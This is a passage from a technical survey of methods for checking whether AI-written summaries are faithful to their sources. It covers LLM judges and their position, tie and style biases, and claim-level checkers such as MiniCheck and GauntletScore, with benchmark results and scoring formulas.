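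More computation did not reliably help the prompted judges. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten answers from the same judge was little better than taking one. The judges did only slightly better when told to consider just the relevant criterion instead of a hierarchy that also covered refusals, completeness and conciseness.

These judges are now old. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 84.9% on JudgeBench, which also shows each pair in both orders, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 59.4%. JudgeBench tests reasoning, not faithfulness, but GPT-5's result suggests that the best judges can now do better than o1's 59.2%.

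Franzone and colleagues published newer results on part of ContextualJudgeBench in September 2026, for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. The best score on faithful summaries was 61.4%, where guessing would score 50%. That score is consistent with 27 correct choices out of 44, which is not enough to rule out guessing. The result is also weak evidence about prompted judges, because most of these models were tested by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two responses, rather than by asking them which summary was better.

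### Order and cycles

A judge may prefer the first or second summary regardless of content. In Liusie and colleagues' experiments on consistency, Llama 2 7B chose the first summary 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with another that differed by only a few words. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge that compared responses still flipped its verdict on 22% of items, while a reward model that scored them one at a time flipped on 0.2%.

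The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and either average the probabilities or count conflicting verdicts as a tie. In Liu and colleagues' tests, averaging raised Mistral 7B's correlation for coherence on SummEval from 0.26 to 0.33, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.37 to 0.39. Asking in both orders doubles the number of judge calls and cannot recover information that the judge never used. For example, if the judge always picks the first summary, counting conflicting verdicts as ties makes every comparison a tie. Liusie and colleagues instead adjusted the probability a summary needs to win, so that each position won half the time. For FlanT5-11B, this raised the share of correct choices on consistency from 70% to 77%.

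A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can represent. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B, on general chatbot answers. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, so these judges were far from random. The Bradley–Terry model treats occasional cycles as noise. With one comparison per pair, a cycle among three summaries gives all three the same value, which is reasonable if they are about equally faithful.

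Best-worst choice has a related weakness, because the other summaries in the set can affect the result. Tripathi and colleagues had the same two judges rank three responses, then replaced one of them. The order of the two unchanged responses reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and where the replacement appeared. An evaluator who uses best-worst choice should therefore vary the sets each summary appears in.

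### Ties and irrelevant features

When two summaries are both faithful, neither is the correct winner, but judges rarely call a tie. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. Four open-weight judges gave both responses the same absolute score in 85% to 93% of cases. When the same judges compared the responses directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though "tie" was an allowed answer.

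Absolute scoring can hide real differences, whereas comparison can lead a judge to report differences that don't exist. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges rated four responses separately from 1 to 10 and often gave several the same rating, even though the test was to find the best one.

If the judge picks at random between equally faithful summaries, the differences it invents average out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for a certain style does not. To measure the effect of style, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had liked less, making it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison and 9% with absolute scores. In a simulated leaderboard, the three lowest-ranked systems rose sharply under pairwise comparison when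 given a more assertive tone, and rose less under absolute scoring.

Absolute scores may have an advantage partly because they are coarse. A small bias can decide a close comparison but may not raise one score above another on a seven-point scale. A scale too coarse to register a confident tone might also miss a minor factual error. The experiments used open models from 2024 and concerned instruction-following and chatbot answers. A judge of faithfulness can check a summary against its source, which may make it less susceptible to style. An evaluator could still test a judge by rewriting some summaries in a more confident tone and checking whether they start winning comparisons.

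### Better is not the same as faithful

Even a perfect comparison can't show that the winning summary is faithful, because every summary in the set may contain errors. If one bridge summary contains the error "eight months" and another repeats it and adds a second, "£3.4 million", the first should win every time, despite its error.

Bradley–Terry values have the same limitation. Adding 10 to the values of A, B and C leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the model has no natural zero. In the example, C's value is 0 only by convention. C could be a summarizer that never makes an error or one that makes an error in every sentence. For the same reason, a value of 1.39 from one set of summarizers can't be compared with a value of 1.39 from another set unless the two sets share summarizers.

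### Reference summaries of known quality

Fixed reference summaries can supply the missing zero. Suppose people have identified a barely acceptable summary, and the evaluator sets its value at 0. A summarizer with a value of 1.39 would then beat this borderline summary 80% of the time, which is more informative than a win rate against a competitor of unknown quality. Several references can form a scale. If the references for the bridge article contain no errors, one error and three errors, a new summary that beats the one with three errors and loses to the one with none lies between them. If the judge later becomes uniformly stricter, it becomes stricter with the references too, so new summaries keep the same positions relative to them.

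PairS already includes a similar procedure, although its purpose is to reduce the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues first ranked a sample of 100 stories from a large collection. They then placed each of the others by binary search, comparing it with the story in the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes about seven comparisons per story. If people graded the 100 sampled stories, each other story's position in the ranking would give it an approximate grade.

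The procedure is harder to use for faithfulness because the judge has to check the sources to compare two summaries, whereas it can compare two stories without knowing what prompted them. References for the bridge article can't be used to judge a summary of a medical report unless the judge reads both documents. It may then be more lenient with the longer or more difficult document, in which case its severity would no longer cancel out. The alternative is to create references for every new source, which requires someone to write or verify at least one faithful summary of each. Like FaithJudge, this approach suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles better than a stream of new documents.

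References also give only a rough answer to the all-or-nothing question. A new summary can beat a reference that has one serious error and still contain a smaller one. To pass the strict rule, it would have to be as faithful as a reference with no errors, and the judge would have to recognize the tie. In Tripathi and colleagues' test, judges recognized ties in fewer than one in ten cases.

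## Checking each claim against the source

A comparison can't show whether the winning summary is faithful, and a single score can't show where a summary went wrong. Claim-level checking does both by splitting a summary into separate claims and deciding for each whether the source supports it. A full check has six steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the bridge repair". Researchers call this decontextualization.
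3. Find the passage in the source that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Quote the passage next to the verdict.
6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole summary.

For the bridge summary, the check looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved a bridge repair. | "The council approved a £2.4 million bridge repair" | Supported |
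| The council approved the repair on Tuesday. | "on Tuesday" | Supported |
| The bridge repair costs £2.4 million. | "£2.4 million bridge repair" | Supported |
| Work on the bridge repair starts in May. | "Work begins in May" | Supported |
| Work on the bridge repair will take eight months. | "will take six months" | Contradicted |

The score is 4 out of 5, but the last row is more useful because it shows the wrong detail and the words in the article that contradict it. A reader can then change "eight" to "six" without reading the whole article.

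### How the main methods differ

Few tools carry out all six steps. Entailment models, for example, are classifiers that estimate whether one text follows from another. They take the source and one sentence of the summary and return probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, without reasons or quoted evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the detector of that name, reports that earlier specialized checkers also tended to miss some facts in a sentence and struggled to combine information from different parts of a source.

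Other tools use questions instead of extracting claims. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write yes-or-no questions about a summary, then answer them once from the summary and once from the article. For example, the answer to "Will the repair take eight months?" is yes according to the bridge summary but no according to its source, so the two contradict each other. If a question can be answered from the summary but not from the article, the summary has added something. This method can only find errors that the questions cover. The model also tended to write only questions with the answer "yes", until they made it write an answer key alongside the questions.

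FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that the evidence supports. Splitting a text this finely requires many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

FineSurE, the evaluator that Liu, Brahma and Henao used as their standard, checks whole sentences. An LLM looks for a factual error in each sentence and names the type of any error it finds, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences without an error. FineSurE also extracts key facts, but uses them to measure completeness and conciseness.

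MiniCheck is a small model trained to check all the facts in a sentence at once. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that supported it only when combined, then a document that included both. If the fact was that a repair will take six months, the two sentences might be "Work begins in May" and "The builders will finish in November". Leaving one out produced a document that no longer supported the claim. A model can't learn to judge such examples just by matching words.

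The best version of MiniCheck had only 770 million parameters. On ten sets of human-labeled claims, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 61% to 70% for earlier specialized checkers. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

### How accurate current checkers are

Those ten datasets, with one added later, form the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran their commercial checker on all 29,320 test claims in the benchmark in November 2026. The checker splits each claim into parts and asks two or three models from different providers about them. It accepts a contradiction only if two models agree.

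GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. On the ten original datasets its average works out at 78.7%, only about 3 points above GPT-4 in 2024. Hobbs and Hinson also tested the three models alone, on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
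| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Models A and B are built to choose among fixed answers, while C is a general-purpose frontier model. C processed each claim whole, in a single call. The difference between its result and GauntletScore's is not statistically significant.

Errors in the human labels may partly explain the slow progress since 2024. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They inspected 344 of these examples. In each, at least one of four LLMs had disagreed with the human label and given reasons that three LLM judges found sound. The label was wrong in 117 of the 344, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the LLM was wrong in 68.

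After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76.0 to 86.0. The best result, 88.7, came from OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because people inspected only the labels that an LLM had disputed. If all four LLMs agreed with a wrong label, it stayed in the data and their answers were scored as correct.

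GauntletScore did better than any other system on the benchmark's CNN/DailyMail summaries, but it caught only 33 of the 57 labeled unfaithful. Some of the 24 it missed may be faithful, because when Seo and colleagues corrected the labels in their own sample from the same dataset, the number labeled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a version of MiniCheck on 120 responses from RAGTruth. The AUROC, the probability that the checker scores a random faithful response above a random unfaithful one, was 0.95 for answers to questions but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the benchmark's other two tasks, one of which is summarization. On Bao and colleagues' deliberately difficult summaries, three versions of MiniCheck had balanced accuracies between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing.

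### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Smaller claims should be easier to check, but splitting a text can introduce new mistakes. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared checking a text whole with splitting it by three methods. WiCE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer chatbot answers. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent:

| Checker and dataset | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE's method | FActScore |
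|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, WiCE | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, WiCE | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, FELM | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FELM | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, two of the three methods improved the performance of AlignScore, the weaker checker, while all three made MiniCheck worse. FActScore's method, which produces the most claims, reduced the stronger checker's performance the most on each dataset.

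Hu and colleagues looked at cases where the checker judged the whole text correctly but made an error after the text was split into claims. Some claims had become vague or lost necessary context, such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out the aircraft and what the factor affects. Other claims repeated each other or changed the original meaning. When an LLM reviewed and repaired FActScore's claims on FELM, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy recovered from 57.9% to 67.0%. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from the search for evidence, since each additional claim required its own search. A summary checker already has the source, so splitting may reduce its accuracy less.

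*MiniCheck* also tested splitting, with the source already supplied. Splitting raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and required two to four times as many checks. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own brought no improvement either. Many sentences do need their context. Before inspecting any labels, Seo and colleagues used an LLM to filter out statements that it could not interpret without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and lost about 42% of their examples. But a checker with the whole source can often guess what "this" refers to.

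Finding the right passage for each claim may matter more than splitting the text into claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had an LLM split 399 rumors from Twitter into smaller claims. Annotators then labeled each claim as true, false or unverified and selected the evidence for it from news articles. When Qwen3-14B judged the original rumors, its macro-F1 was 0.56 without splitting, 0.59 when all the evidence was repeated after each smaller claim, and 0.63 when each claim came with only its own evidence.

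In both split conditions, the model also received the correct human label for every smaller claim. Without those labels, matching each claim with its own evidence gave 0.55, slightly worse than no splitting. The 0.63 is therefore an upper limit that assumes a checker makes no mistakes on the smaller claims. On another dataset, where the model had neither the labels nor the selected evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

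Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system sometimes left a complex statement whole and accepted it when the evidence supported only part of it. GauntletScore avoided some such errors on CNN/DailyMail. It was right about 15 summaries that model A misjudged, and in eight of them it isolated a single wrong detail by reading the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting probably helps most when a summary has several sentences and one mistake, and a single short sentence may be better left whole.

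### Claims that depend on several passages

Checking a claim sometimes requires more than one passage. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary of a television interview states that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems outside their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview first says that such factors are within the airlines' control, then accepts that weather is not. A checker that finds only the first remark would approve the whole claim, although the expert ends up disagreeing with the airlines only about labor.

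Seo and colleagues measured this weakness with HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which includes complex claims about tables and other structured data. MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 10 points below o1's on HoVer and 16 points below on CoverBench, but only 3 points below on the LLM-AggreFact examples. Training a similar small model on artificial claims that require several steps of reasoning raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

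Splitting can also hide an error in how a summary connects facts. Suppose a source reports that a storm hit the town on Monday and that the council approved a bridge repair on Tuesday, without linking the two. If a summary says the council approved the repair because of the storm, a checker might extract one claim about the storm and one about the approval. The source supports both claims, so the false causal link is never checked. Hu and colleagues list missing logical relationships like this one among the errors that splitting introduces.

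### What counts as one claim

Claim-level checking produces a verdict for each claim, but a summary's score is still the share of claims that are supported, so it depends on how the summary is split. With the same error about the duration, the bridge summary scores 1 out of 2 when split by sentence and 4 out of 5 when split by fact. It would score 6 out of 7 if the splitter added "There is a bridge" and "There is a council".

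Splitting methods differ about as much on real texts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, VeriScore, which keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable, extracted an average of 5.1 claims per FELM answer, while FActScore extracted 8.7. If each method finds one wrong claim in an average answer, the answer scores about 0.80 with VeriScore and 0.89 with FActScore. A user who requires 0.85 would reject the answer with VeriScore and accept it with FActScore.

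People and models don't always find the same number of claims in a text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators found different numbers of claims in 66 of 277 sentences, with ChatGPT finding more in 48 and fewer in 18. Human labels therefore can't calibrate a checker's share of supported claims unless the people and the checker judge the same claims, or the evaluator maps one share onto the other.

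There is also no natural claim size to use as the standard. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) chooses how finely to split claims based on the verifier's confidence, because confidence and accuracy rose together in its tests. This may improve the verdicts, but it also makes the number of claims, the score's denominator, depend on the verifier. Replacing the verifier could therefore change a summary's score even if every verdict were correct.

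An evaluator can avoid the denominator with the all-or-nothing rule, which takes the lowest of the claims' scores. Because one false alarm can then decide the result, Hu and colleagues instead used the harmonic mean, which a very low score pulls down sharply and a moderately low one does not:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of the $n$ claims, each from 0 to 1. If four claims score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.21 and the text fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the fifth scores 0.3, perhaps because the checker is unsure about a paraphrase, the harmonic mean is 0.66 and the text passes. Both texts would fail if the minimum score were used instead of the harmonic mean.

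### What counts as supported

Each verdict also depends on a threshold. Suppose an entailment model gives the five bridge claims probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.62 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, four of the five claims count as supported. With a threshold of 0.7, three do. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a score of 0.71.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) evaluated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models each wrote separate summaries of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, 1,800 summaries in all. A small entailment model compared every sentence with the trial record. A sentence counted as faithful if its entailment probability exceeded 0.5, and a summary's score was the share of its sentences that met this threshold.

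The average entailment probability was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. Taken literally, these averages suggest that the trial records supported few of the sentences. One annotator rated 51 outputs from 1 to 3 on six criteria. The outputs averaged 2.29 for factual accuracy but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, so the low probabilities could partly reflect real errors. But across the 51 outputs, average entailment correlated at only 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings and at −0.06 with the ratings for avoiding unsupported claims. The share of sentences above 0.5 correlated with the ratings more weakly and less consistently than the average did.

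Williams argues that entailment models give normal scores to plausible additions that don't contradict the source. This explanation is doubtful because a working entailment model should classify such additions as neither entailed nor contradicted. The small model may instead have handled the long trial records badly. The ratings are also noisy because they come from one annotator and cover 51 outputs.

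Williams then gave the summarizers relevant medical abstracts to read, which raised the share of "faithful" sentences by 0.013, a statistically significant increase. But this share is only weakly related to human ratings, so the increase doesn't show that readers would find the new summaries more faithful.

*MiniCheck* uses a threshold of 0.5 and reports that small changes to it have little effect, because most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1. But extreme scores are not necessarily accurate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that the calibration of such probabilities varies from task to task and that accuracy can be near chance even when confidence is high.

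Tools also differ in how they score a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the bridge summary also gave 1932 as the year the bridge was built, it would score 4 out of 6 under MiniCheck's rule, which counts such claims as unsupported, and 5 out of 6 under a rule that penalizes only contradictions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the evaluation tool DeepEval penalizes only contradictions. Answers written with retrieved documents scored about 0.90 for faithfulness, while answers written without documents scored 0.98, because there was nothing for them to contradict.

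Two checkers that apply the same rule with similar accuracy can still give different scores. Suppose the source supports 90% of a summarizer's claims. At the error rates in Hobbs and Hinson's sample, model A would accept 84% of the claims and model C only 74%, although their balanced accuracies differ by less than a point. So judges still differ in severity when they check single claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in a Llama model's.

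### Weighting claims by harm

A plain share treats a wrong drug dose like a wrong weekday. In the earlier medical summary with 20 claims, either error gives 0.95. An evaluator can give each claim a weight $w_i$ for the harm an error could do:

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the source supports claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the dose has a weight of 10 and each of the other 19 claims has a weight of 1, a wrong dose lowers the score to 19/29, or 0.66, and a wrong weekday lowers it to 28/29, or 0.97. If the dose has a weight of 100, a wrong dose lowers the score to 19/119, or 0.16. The weights depend on how much harm each error could do, which no checker can learn from the source, so someone with medical knowledge has to set them before scoring starts.

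Harmful errors are common enough to matter. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from LLM summaries. They found hallucinations in about 190 sentences (1.47%) and classed 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect a diagnosis or treatment. Reporting the number of major errors separately may be safer than any weighted average, because correct claims about minor details can't dilute the count.

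### Errors that people can check

Supporters of claim-level checking can reply that a badly calibrated score matters less when readers can see the errors. A reader who sees "eight months" beside "will take six months" doesn't need to know whether 0.8 is a good score. Gilhuly and Shahzad suggest that their question-based method could locate and even correct errors while a summarizer is in use.

A record of each verdict also helps developers find faults in the checker. Hobbs and Hinson traced every GauntletScore verdict to the stage that decided it. When the first two models confidently agreed that a claim was supported, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time. But a rule that compared numbers in the claim with numbers in the source rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson have published the verdicts but not the prompts or the evidence behind them,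 so outsiders can't repeat this analysis.

The more flags are correct, the more work they save a reviewer. On CNN/DailyMail, GauntletScore flagged 58 summaries, and 33 of them were unfaithful according to the human labels. On RAGTruth, where only 8% of the claims are unsupported, its error rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about three flagged claims to find each real error, but reading all 3,430 or so flagged claims is still far less work than reading all 16,371 claims.

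The reply is weaker for errors that the checker misses, because the table marks those claims "supported" and a reviewer has little reason to look at them. The quoted evidence makes such a mistake easy to see, but only for someone who reads that row. An evaluator can estimate how many errors the checker missed by having people check a random sample of the claims that passed.

### What the summary leaves out

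A checker that starts from the summary can't find what the summary leaves out. "The council approved a bridge repair" scores 1 out of 1, which is higher than the original bridge summary's score, even though the original gives four correct details. A summarizer can improve its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong. A summary of a clinical trial that omits a serious side effect can pass every check and still mislead a patient.

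To find omissions, a checker has to split the source instead. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two directions on short answers, each with a reference answer in place of a source. Some answers contained only half of the reference's content, and the judge was supposed to call these "partially supported". The table shows how many it labeled correctly:

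| Judge | Splitting the answer | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 74.5% |

The prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness, which accounts for some of the gap. On another dataset, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole with a rubric.

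Splitting the source is harder for summaries, because a summary should leave out most of the source. Before checking for omissions, someone has to decide which points the summary must include. For a clinical trial these might be the main result and the serious side effects, but a doctor, a patient and an insurer could each need a different list.
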